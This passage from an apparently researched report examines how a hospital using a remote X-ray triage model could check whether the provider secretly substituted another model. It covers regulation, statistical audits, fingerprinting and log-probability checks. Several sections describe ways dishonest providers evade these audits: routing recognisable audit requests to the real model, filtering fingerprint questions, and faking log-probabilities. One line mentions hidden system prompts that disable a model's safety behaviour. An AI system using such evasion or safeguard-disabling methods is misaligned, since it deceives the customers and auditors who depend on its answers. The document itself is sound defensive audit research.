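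6. The evidence needs stated error rates. At 100 X-rays a day, the hospital sends 36,500 a year. A check with a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer would wrongly flag about 365 of them. If the provider substituted on one request in 1,000, the same year would contain about 36 real cases, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. The rates also need conditions attached, because benign variation differs between deployments and a false-alarm rate measured on one type of chip may not hold on another.

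7. Delay and cost have to suit the task. A method that doubles the price of a score may be acceptable for a scan that already costs hundreds of dollars, and hopeless for a service that answers millions of cheap requests. Acceptable delay depends mostly on whether the hospital wants to check an answer before using it or investigate it afterwards.

### Checking before use and investigating afterwards

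Checking the evidence before using a score can prevent harm. The hospital's software would hold each score until the evidence arrived, and would send the image to the urgent list if the evidence failed or came late. A delay of a few minutes may be tolerable for triage, because radiologists take some time to reach a new image. Software that brakes a car has only a fraction of a second to act. The hospital also needs a way to work without the score. If 1% of honest answers fail the check, the urgent list gains about one unnecessary image a day, which is manageable. If 20% fail, the list is no longer much use for finding urgent patients.

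After an incident, investigators can wait days or weeks and may need to examine only one answer, so they can use methods that would be too slow to run on every answer. Zhou and colleagues cite a cryptographic system, zkLLM, that takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes per proof, a single machine would take 25 hours to cover one day's X-rays, even if each answer needed only one proof. That speed would still be practical for proving one disputed answer.

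But the provider has to preserve the necessary material when the model answers. If it commits to the input, output and configuration that night, an investigator can later demand the computationally intensive proof for only the patient who was harmed. If it saves nothing, investigators can't reconstruct what ran, however long they have. The provider also has to make its commitments before learning which answers an auditor will check. Otherwise, it can use version 4.1 for those answers and the substitute for the rest.

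Randomly checking a small share of answers afterwards can deter cheating. Suppose the provider substitutes another model on 2% of the hospital's yearly requests, which is 730 answers, and the hospital checks a random 1% of all answers with a method that detects every substitution it checks. The chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99⁷³⁰, or about 99.9%. But the chance that the sample includes the injured patient's answer is only 1%, so the provider needs to preserve evidence for the other 99% as well.

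The consequences of a mistake also differ. A false alarm before use takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time. A false finding after an incident could make the provider liable for an injury it did not cause, so a court may reasonably insist on a much lower error rate than the hospital's software does. How long the evidence lasts can also matter, because some errors take longer to discover than others. A missed collapsed lung is usually discovered quickly, but a small tumour that the model missed on a chest X-ray may not be discovered for a year or more.

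### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product laws in Annex I. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it was published on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. The medical-device regulation is one of the Annex I product laws, so the later date would probably apply to the triage model if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

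Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private hospital might therefore use a triage service for years without the duties applying. The hospital would also have trouble telling whether they had started to apply, because it can't see from outside whether the service's design has changed.

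Once the duties apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the aim as a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. That list includes the period of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but not the model's version.

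The provider of a triage system could hardly use its logs to identify a substantial modification if the logs didn't record which version ran. So there is a good argument that Article 12 implies version records, even though it doesn't mention them. But those records would still be the provider's own statements, and Article 12 doesn't require a signature, a commitment or any other protection against false entries.

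Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to do the same for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For a remote service, the most informative records are on the provider's machines. The hospital has no duty to keep records it does not control, and Article 26 does not entitle it to them.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. The hospital could do all of this without knowing which model answered, but its report would then have to rely on the name in the log. The provider receives that report first and can also alter the records that would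 confirm it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closest to guaranteeing the quality of the answers. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Finck (2025) reads the article's robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. A provider that quietly switched to a much worse model might well breach the consistency requirement. The hospital could try to prove the breach by measuring accuracy, but it would face the difficulties described above in counting rare misses.

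The cybersecurity part of Article 15 is less useful here. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A provider that substitutes a model on its own servers is not a third party. Resellers are third parties, but they usually don't need to exploit a vulnerability to substitute a model, because customers willingly send them their requests.

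### US guidance on changing a device

US rules for medical devices deal more directly with a model that changes after approval. The US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has issued final guidance titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that such a plan lets a manufacturer update an AI-enabled device without a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. The guidance also addresses labelling, quality systems and the kinds of change that still need a new submission.

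Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, based on the December 2024 version of the guidance, describes three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. For the triage model, a plan might allow retraining on new X-rays as long as the updated model still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed test set.

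Under such a plan, a US hospital would ask whether the model that answered was an authorised update. The three parts could help settle which versions qualify, but none would let the hospital check which version scored a particular image. Labelling may tell it which version should be running, but that is again the manufacturer's statement. The guidance is also weaker than a statute. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's warning that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

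### Seven groups of frameworks

Zhou and colleagues looked for the missing requirement more widely. They compared seven groups of security frameworks, standards and regulations with six security goals, one of which is that the served model and the bill match what the customer contracted for. The groups were:

- the OWASP Top 10, a list of security risks for language-model applications;
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques;
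- the Cloud Security Alliance's threat taxonomy and testing guide;
- the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST, with its profile for generative AI;
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI;
- the EU AI Act;
- China's interim measures on generative AI, with a related national standard.

None of the seven frameworks reviewed requires a provider to let customers check which model handled a request or whether the token count on the bill is right. Several have related provisions on supply chains, but these protect the provider from its suppliers and give customers no protection from the provider. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, for example, address malicious model files that enter a service from outside.

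The AI Act's text supports the finding. Zhou and colleagues based their rating on Articles 15, 50 and 55, which cover robustness and cybersecurity, the marking of synthetic content, and duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, but the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 are more relevant to attribution. These duties would help the hospital somewhat, because the provider would have records for a regulator to examine, but they would not let the hospital verify that the records are true.

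For the other six groups, the finding depends on Zhou and colleagues' own reading of the documents. Their comparison was also designed for language-model services and omits the FDA's guidance and European medical-device law, either of which might matter more to this hospital than a list of software risks. Ansari compared three regimes, from the EU, the US and the UK, that set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, and found that these thresholds impose no duty on inference, the running of a trained model. His finding doesn't apply to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which depend on how people use a system and do extend to its operation. For now, if the hospital wants to verify which model answered, it will probably have to negotiate that right in its contract.

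## Statistical tests on the returned answers

Even without a contractual right to proof, the hospital can send its own requests to the endpoint and study the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot adopt any of the stronger protections against a provider, which rely on cryptography or hardware, without the provider's help. A statistical test requires only a batch of answers and something to compare them with, and many of these tests cost less than a dollar.

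### The audit as a hypothesis test

The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what an honest endpoint would do. In its simplest form, it states that the endpoint's distribution over answers, *Q*, equals that of a trusted reference, *P*:

H₀: *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the audit.

The auditor then reduces all the answers to one number and computes a p-value, the probability of a number at least that extreme if H₀ is true. If the p-value falls below a level α chosen beforehand, often 0.05, the auditor flags the endpoint. As long as H₀ describes honest service correctly, α limits the false-alarm rate, the probability of flagging an honest endpoint. The test's power is the probability of flagging an endpoint that substitutes another model. If the power is low, passing the test is almost no evidence that the endpoint is honest.

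### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for language models. The auditor sends each prompt several times to the endpoint and equally often to a trusted copy of the model, with the same decoding settings. The test compares the answers with a string kernel, a function that gives two strings a similarity score, because long answers from the same model are rarely identical and counting exact matches would be of little use. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. Answers to different prompts score zero.

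The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which combines three averages:

MMD = (mean similarity of two reference answers) + (mean similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (mean similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer).

If both samples come from the same distribution, an endpoint answer resembles a reference answer about as much as it resembles another endpoint answer, and the terms roughly cancel.

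Suppose the reference returns "no acute findings" and "no acute changes" for one X-ray, while the endpoint returns "lungs appear clear" and "lungs look clear". If each word is a token and similarity is the number of matching tokens divided by three, the similarity is 2/3 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The MMD is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 0 = 4/3.

To judge whether 4/3 is large, the auditor pools the four answers, splits them into two new pairs and recomputes the MMD. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, the labels on the answers are interchangeable, so the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one. Of the six possible splits, the real one and its mirror image give 4/3, and the other four give −2/3. The p-value is therefore 1/3, even though the two original pairs have no word in common. With ten answers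 on each side there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. In practice, the auditor computes the MMD for a random sample of splits.

Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 short Wikipedia excerpts as prompts and five open models. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. It did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected most swaps between entirely different models every time. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, where power was 75%. These included replacing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 8-billion version, which would save a dishonest provider a lot of money.

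In summer 2024, the group tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each claiming to serve one of four Llama models. Running these models at 16 bits is common practice, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. On the most expensive endpoint, a test with one set of prompts cost between $0.14 and $0.93. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

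The audit is more than two years old and is no guide to today's suppliers, but it still illustrates how little one can infer from a failed test. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their answers looked less varied than the reference's, which a changed decoding setting could have caused. By the MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This distance doesn't show that Perplexity was serving GPT-3.5 Turbo or any other model. A large distance doesn't imply worse answers either. On a set of coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were.

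### Quantized copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues later trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 training answers per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell entirely different models apart about 98% of the time, so the method can detect a model's style, but quantization apparently doesn't change that style.

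Benchmarks were not much better at distinguishing the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 8-bit copies of five models all scored within half a percentage point of the originals. Some other benchmarks showed larger gaps. Llama-3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of competition maths problems. But a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame such a drop on that setting, and few auditors can afford to repeat a benchmark often enough to rule out chance.

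Cai and colleagues also applied the MMD test to 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. The test did better on 70-billion-weight models, but when the provider used the quantized copy for only 20% of answers and the original for the rest, power fell to about 0.05. The test flags honest endpoints at the same rate, so its result was useless in that case. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who used the same kernel on similar prompts and detected 8-bit copies fairly well. Other evidence, described below, suggests that 8-bit copies are often hard to detect.

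The loss of power under mixing follows from how the MMD works. It is the squared distance between the average features of two distributions. If a share ρ of answers comes from a substitute *R*, the endpoint's average moves only a fraction ρ of the way from *P* towards *R*, and so

MMD(*P*, (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*R*) = ρ² · MMD(*P*, *R*).

At a substitution rate of 20%, the signal is 4% of its full size. The random error in the MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers as when every answer is substituted. At a substitution rate of 2%, the auditor needs about 2,500 times as many.

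Counting unusual answers is more efficient than comparing averages. Zhang and colleagues have endpoints generate random digits or short strings, and count the answers that the claimed model would rarely give. If such "tells" make up a share *a* of the claimed model's answers, a share *q* of the substitute's and a share *f* of the endpoint's, the estimated substitution rate is

ρ = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

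For example, if *a* is 2%, *q* is 50% and *f* is 11.6%, then ρ is 20%. When the auditor has seen enough tells in advance to calibrate the test, the number of requests needed grows roughly with 1/ρ, not 1/ρ². At a 30% substitution rate, the method had a mean power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017, but only pairs of models that Zhang and colleagues had found different enough for the method to work were included. By the 1/ρ rule, detecting a 2% rate would take about 15 times as many requests as detecting a 30% rate.

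### Selective routing and the rank-based test

These figures all hold only if the provider treats an auditor's requests like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that recognises likely audit requests can answer those with the claimed model and use the substitute for ordinary customers. The audit then tests only the claimed model, so sending more requests of the same kind won't help. Tests that repeat the same few prompts are especially vulnerable to this.

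In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use real users' prompts and send each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor also generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted local copy of the claimed model. All 101 answers are scored using the local model's list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The further down the list an answer's tokens appear, the higher its score. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of the local ones, its rank is 0.37. If the endpoint is running the claimed model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor uses the Cramér–von Mises test to measure how far they depart from an even spread.

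With 100 requests per audit, the rank-based test clearly outperformed the MMD test on two of three 4-bit copies and slightly outperformed it on the third. It also reliably detected hidden system prompts designed to disable a model's safety behaviour. But neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, two small open models, which supports the more pessimistic results of Cai and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested whether a provider could spot their audits. Ordinary-looking prompts make the audits harder to spot, though a provider might still notice something unusual about the account that sends them.

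### Allowing for honest differences: API-TAIL

Making a test more sensitive creates a different problem, because it can also flag differences in how a model is served. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers serving the same open model, their audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to real differences in quantization and kernels. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one Mistral endpoint every time. The service apparently dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

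*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, uses a composite null hypothesis to tolerate legitimate differences in configuration. An endpoint counts as honest if any one of a list of legitimate configurations could have produced its answers. The test tries to separate these differences from occasional substitution by how they affect a batch of answers. A provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to affect the whole batch, whereas occasional substitution leaves most answers untouched and adds a few that are very unusual for the claimed model.

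The auditor first runs the claimed model over each returned answer to find the probability it gives to each token. A token's surprisal is its log-probability with the sign reversed, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. Some answers are naturally less predictable than others, and the score corrects for this:

*z*(*T*) = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²).

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t* when the model runs at temperature *T*, and *H*ₜ and σₜ² are the expected value and variance of the surprisal at that position. If the answer came from the claimed model at that temperature, *z* is approximately a standard normal variable and exceeds 3 about once in 740 answers. Suppose the two tokens in the first section's vocabulary keep their probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 throughout a 30-token answer. The less likely token should appear about eight times. If it appears 16 times,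 *z* is about 3.3.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's real temperature, and a higher one makes all the answers more surprising. The next step is therefore to choose one effective temperature for the whole batch of *N* answers, between 0.30 and 1.80, that brings the sum of the scores as close to zero as possible:

*T̂* = arg min | *z*₁(*T*) + … + *z*_N(*T*) |.

This alignment accounts for a shift shared by the whole batch, and a few extreme answers affect it only modestly. In one set of trials, substituting 10% of the answers moved the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567. Without alignment, the test would have to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and its power fell to zero in three of the four conditions tested.

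The auditor then counts *K*, the number of answers whose *z* is still above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers from the claimed model under each configuration *c* on the list, simulates many honest audits and finds the 95th percentile of *K*. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles:

τ = max over *c* of *q*₀.₉₅(*K* | *c*).

An endpoint fails if *K* is greater than τ. For audits of 200 answers, τ was between 5 and 8. The lists contained 16 to 19 configurations, with various temperatures, a default system prompt, penalties for repeating words and quantized copies of the weights. API-TAIL thus treats some quantized copies as legitimate, so the hospital would have to remove from the list any that it had not assessed.

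### How well API-TAIL worked

The evaluation used 143,955 answers from 26 endpoints classed as honest, which served either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and from six models acting as substitutes. API-TAIL's simulated substitution audits mixed a substitute's real answers with answers generated locally from the claimed model. The results below are for 200 requests, and the power figures are for audits in which 10% of answers were substituted.

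| Claimed model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power, lowest to highest across substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 0.035 | 0.33–1.00 |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.002 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.003 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics chip. Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and condition, with a median of 0.99. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests had no power against the main substitutes in the two short-answer conditions. API-TAIL's developers adapted these tests, which calls for some caution, but a separate check closer to the original MMD procedure also detected nothing.

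The failures are more worrying for the hospital. All three weak results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model at the same size. When Qwen's developer served that release and the answers were long, power was 0.00, and it reached only 0.07 even with 25% of answers substituted and 400 requests. Power was 0.69 when another company served the same release, so the result depends on how the substitute runs as well as on which model it is. For the hospital, the equivalent would be version 4.0 answering in place of 4.1, which could easily happen if a provider forgot to update some of its servers.

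A low substitution rate is also hard to detect. If the provider substitutes 2% of the time, a batch of 200 contains about four answers from the other model. Even if all four scored above 3, the count would not reach a threshold of five or more unless some answers from the advertised model also scored above 3.

The false-alarm rates depend on which configurations are listed as legitimate. When API-TAIL's developers removed the penalty settings from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269 on short answers. Another endpoint, whose documentation says that it adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Those failures were false alarms only if the customer had agreed to the prompt. API-TAIL's developers also classified 26 endpoints as honest without proof, relying on the providers' own descriptions and a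 short test of whether the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of them had been substituting another model unnoticed, its low failure rate would have counted in the test's favour.

### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flagged endpoint really substitutes also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that 2% of endpoints substitute, and that the test has a power of 0.69, as it did for one of the Qwen substitutes with long answers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of flags that are correct is

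(0.02 × 0.69) / (0.02 × 0.69 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.22.

An audit of 1,000 endpoints would produce about 14 correct flags and 49 false ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the highest that API-TAIL recorded in that condition, it would produce about two false flags, and 88% of all flags would be correct. With perfect power but a 5% false-alarm rate, only 29% of flags would be correct, so lowering the false-alarm rate can matter more than raising the power.

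The 2% is an assumption, and for some markets it is far too low. Zhang and colleagues cite the audit of unofficial resellers mentioned earlier, in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. If 45% of endpoints substituted another model, 92% of flags would be correct even at the 5% false-alarm rate. A hospital that buys directly from a reputable developer should start from a much lower figure than one buying from an unknown reseller.

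Repeating the audit helps if false alarms are random. If 2% of endpoints substitute another model and the false-alarm rate is 5%, about 80% of the endpoints that fail two independent audits are substituting. But an honest provider with an unlisted system prompt will probably fail again for the same reason. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should ask the provider about its settings and rerun the calibration with those settings.

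A pass is also limited evidence against substitution. At a power of 0.69, it lowers the probability of substitution from 2% to about 0.7%, but in the condition where power was 0.00, the probability stays at about 2%.

### Which answers were substituted

Even a correct flag on the triage endpoint does not show whether the patient's answer was among those substituted. The flag is also based on new requests, sent months after the patient's X-ray.

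Alternatively, an auditor with the weights could in principle apply API-TAIL to the explanations in the hospital's log from the week of the injury, because the test needs only one answer per prompt and works on ordinary requests. This would avoid selective routing, because those requests were real. The auditor would have to calibrate the threshold on similar requests, and the log would need to contain the full prompts.

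Even then, a single answer's score would rarely establish which model produced it. In the earlier example, unusual answers made up 2% of the claimed model's output and 50% of the substitute's, and 20% of requests went to the substitute. An unusual answer then has an 86% chance of having come from the substitute, which might justify further investigation but is a weak basis for holding a company liable. An ordinary-looking answer still has an 11% chance, because half of the substitute's answers look ordinary. If the substitution rate were 2%, even an unusual answer would have only about a one in three chance of having come from the substitute.

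### Closed models and drift

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the claimed model's weights, since the auditor has to compute its token probabilities. For an open model, anyone with sufficient hardware can download them. For a closed one such as the triage model, only the provider or someone it trusts can run these tests. The hospital could ask for an independent auditor to hold a copy of version 4.1 in confidence, but that again requires the provider's agreement. (Some endpoints return token probabilities themselves, which allow stronger checks; see "Fingerprints, token probabilities and challenge questions".)

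If the hospital buys a closed model through a reseller, it can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this with five simple prompts, each of which has the model choose from a short list of options such as numbers or colours. Models have different favourites. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official endpoint, then 50 per prompt from the reseller, and compares the frequencies with a chi-squared test. To combine the five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅, Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

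*C* = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)], with combined p-value ½ − arctan(*C*)/π.

This lets one revealing prompt outweigh several uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another and detected most replacements easily, including several within the same model family. They estimated that an audit would cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. But these figures are for complete replacement, and the test repeats five fixed prompts, which a dishonest reseller could learn to recognise. A configuration change could also cause the test to flag the correct model. A hospital that suspects the developer itself cannot rely on the official endpoint for comparison.

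The hospital can still look for drift, meaning a change in the endpoint's behaviour over time. Gao and colleagues note that the reference sample for their test can be the same endpoint's earlier answers. If the hospital kept the prompts and answers from its original assessment, it can repeat the prompts and use the MMD test to compare the new answers with the old ones, without seeing any weights. A significant difference suggests that the system has changed since the assessment, whether through new weights or an ordinary software update. If the provider was already serving another model during the assessment, the comparison will not reveal the substitution. Short faults can also occur between audits, so the hospital would need to test regularly.

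Drift is easier to detect in the triage model's numerical score than in its text, assuming that the score normally varies only by rounding. The hospital could resend 150 old X-rays and compare the scores. If the provider sends 2% of requests to another model whose scores are visibly different, the hospital has a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed score. If the model returned only an urgent or non-urgent label, the hospital would need many more images, since two versions agree on most easy cases. A provider can also easily recognise resent images, and a dishonest one could return the old scores.

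## Fingerprints, token probabilities and challenge questions

If a statistical test flags the triage endpoint, the hospital learns that something differs from version 4.1, but not which model has been answering. Auditors use fingerprinting to try to find out which one. Most fingerprinting methods perform identification, in which an auditor picks from a list of candidate models the one that best fits the answers. The hospital needs verification, in which the auditor accepts or rejects one claimed model, whatever else might be running.

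A method that always picks a name from its list can identify the listed models accurately and still fail at verification, because it will pick a name even when the real model isn't on the list. Suppose the list contains version 4.1 and 41 models from other companies, and the provider has replaced 4.1 with a fine-tuned copy without telling users. The method will probably return "4.1", the closest match. It could make this mistake even if it never confused any two of the 42 listed models.

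### Eight questions, 42 models

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a tool for security testers to identify the model behind an application. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers similarly under different system prompts and temperatures. Their candidates included ethical questions, sentences in mixed languages and harmful requests, which models tend to refuse in characteristic words. They also included questions about the model's own training, where an invented answer is as useful as a true one if the model gives it consistently.

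Pasquini and colleagues selected eight questions from about 50 candidates. An embedding model turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network takes all eight lists and predicts which model answered. They trained the network on answers from 75 configurations of each of 42 models, then tested it on system prompts and settings not used in training. Average accuracy was 95.3%, and the first three questions alone gave about 90%. Accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, because the network confused it with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

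A second version of LLMmap stores a signature for each model and picks the nearest one, so users can add models without retraining the network. It was 91% accurate for models used in training and 81.2% accurate for models added later. Another classifier decides whether the model is on the list, and was right about 82% of the time. This decision is the closest to verification, but 82% is much less impressive here than in a choice among 42 models, because guessing can be right half the time when there are only two options.

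Closely related models remain hard to tell apart. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to look for the parents of 22 derived models, and the true parent ranked first in only five cases and among the top three in 11. A provider that knows the questions can also interfere with the test. Pasquini and colleagues tried a filter that detected two kinds of revealing answer and replaced them with another model's answers, which cut accuracy by more than half. Switching to other kinds of question restored most of the lost accuracy.

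### Asking the model its name

Asking an endpoint which model it runs is easy but unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found that few models give their own name correctly, and those that do usually give only the family. Only one of those tested, an early Mistral model, gave its exact version. Others gave a competitor's name. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind as its maker. These errors usually come from training on text that another company's model generated.

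A model's answer when asked its name is weak evidence of whether the provider has substituted another model. Models can misidentify themselves, and the provider can put any name in the system prompt. The question is still useful as a fingerprint, because different models make different mistakes about themselves.

### What the reseller audits found

*Real Money, Fake Models* reports the audit of unofficial resellers mentioned in earlier sections. Its researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. In late 2025, they used an extended version of LLMmap to test eight models on each of three services. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the claimed one. Another three matched the claimed model, but their answers were over 1.25 times as far from its stored signature as the official endpoint's answers.

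To estimate error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. The model equality test missed substitutes 18.7% of the time. These rates are encouraging, but LLMmap could already identify all three substitute models, and a reseller might use one that it can't identify.

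At two resellers, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion weights. A plausible explanation is that the real model was missing from the reference list and GLM was the nearest entry. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while a 7-billion-weight Qwen model got 3.3%. The matches were also poor, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM signature, whereas official GPT-5 answers were 13.1 from the GPT-5 signature. In two other mismatches, the endpoint matched a larger model than the one claimed (GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini), a substitution that would probably not save money.

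The finding that 11 of 24 endpoints failed is better supported than any statement about what those endpoints were running, though the resellers may still be at fault. The researchers say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

A correct match can also mislead. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% at the official endpoint. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning budget reduced or switched off. If they are right, a hospital using one of these endpoints would have had the right model with settings that made it much less accurate, and a fingerprint would not have revealed the problem.

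### Comparing token probabilities

An endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives an auditor much more information per response than one that returns only text. An auditor needs about 1,900 samples to estimate a token probability of 0.73 to within 0.02 from text alone. A returned log-probability of −0.31 gives the same information in one response.

The check requires a copy of the claimed model's weights. The auditor feeds the prompt *x* and the returned tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ through the copy, which takes one pass and generates nothing. If the endpoint reported the log-probability *ℓ*ₜ for the token at position *t*, the average disagreement is

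Δ = (1/*n*) Σₜ | *ℓ*ₜ − log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) |.

Suppose the endpoint returns log-probabilities of −0.31, −1.20 and −2.30 for three tokens. If the copy gives −0.33, −1.17 and −2.36, the mean absolute difference Δ is about 0.04, which could be due to rounding. If the copy gives −0.90, −0.40 and −4.10, Δ is about 1.1, and a different model is the more likely explanation.

Setting the threshold between these cases is difficult because one model's log-probabilities shift with the hardware and software that run it, due to the rounding differences described earlier. The threshold has to allow for those shifts, so it will also pass any substitute whose log-probabilities stay within the same range, as those of a lightly quantized model may well do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists fine-tuning, quantization, changed system prompts, new kernels and different chips as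 things that can change the log-probabilities. The method therefore detects changes well but is poor at identifying their cause.

A dishonest provider can defeat the comparison because nothing proves that the reported log-probabilities came from the model that wrote the text. The provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, run the claimed model over that answer once, and report the claimed model's log-probabilities. These would match almost perfectly. The text might still be improbable under the claimed model, which API-TAIL measures.

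Access to token probabilities also varies. Some serving software will score any text the caller supplies, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes this access. Commercial services offer less access. In tests for *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini returned log-probabilities for the tokens they generated, but the other closed endpoints rejected the request or returned nothing usable. When a service returns only text, an auditor can estimate probabilities by sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) used up to 16 samples per prompt, which is enough for a test that needs only a rough ranking of probabilities but far too few for the comparison above.

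### Descent from a known model

In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee tested whether an auditor can tell if an endpoint serves a descendant of a known model. The auditor sees only ordinary traffic with one log-probability per token, and cannot choose the prompts or plant marks in the model. Kim and Lee's score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 1.00 across 182 variants in six families. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-descendant, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The non-descendants came from the same family, which makes the task harder.

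If the two groups' scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85, the lower end of that range, would give a power of only about 43% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Kim and Lee also found that the score could not show which descendant was running, that an adversarial system prompt defeated it, and that the signal disappeared without log-probabilities. They recommend the method for triage, to decide which endpoints to examine more closely. It would be least useful where the hospital most needs help, because an 8-bit copy of version 4.1 and a carelessly fine-tuned copy are both descendants of version 4.1.

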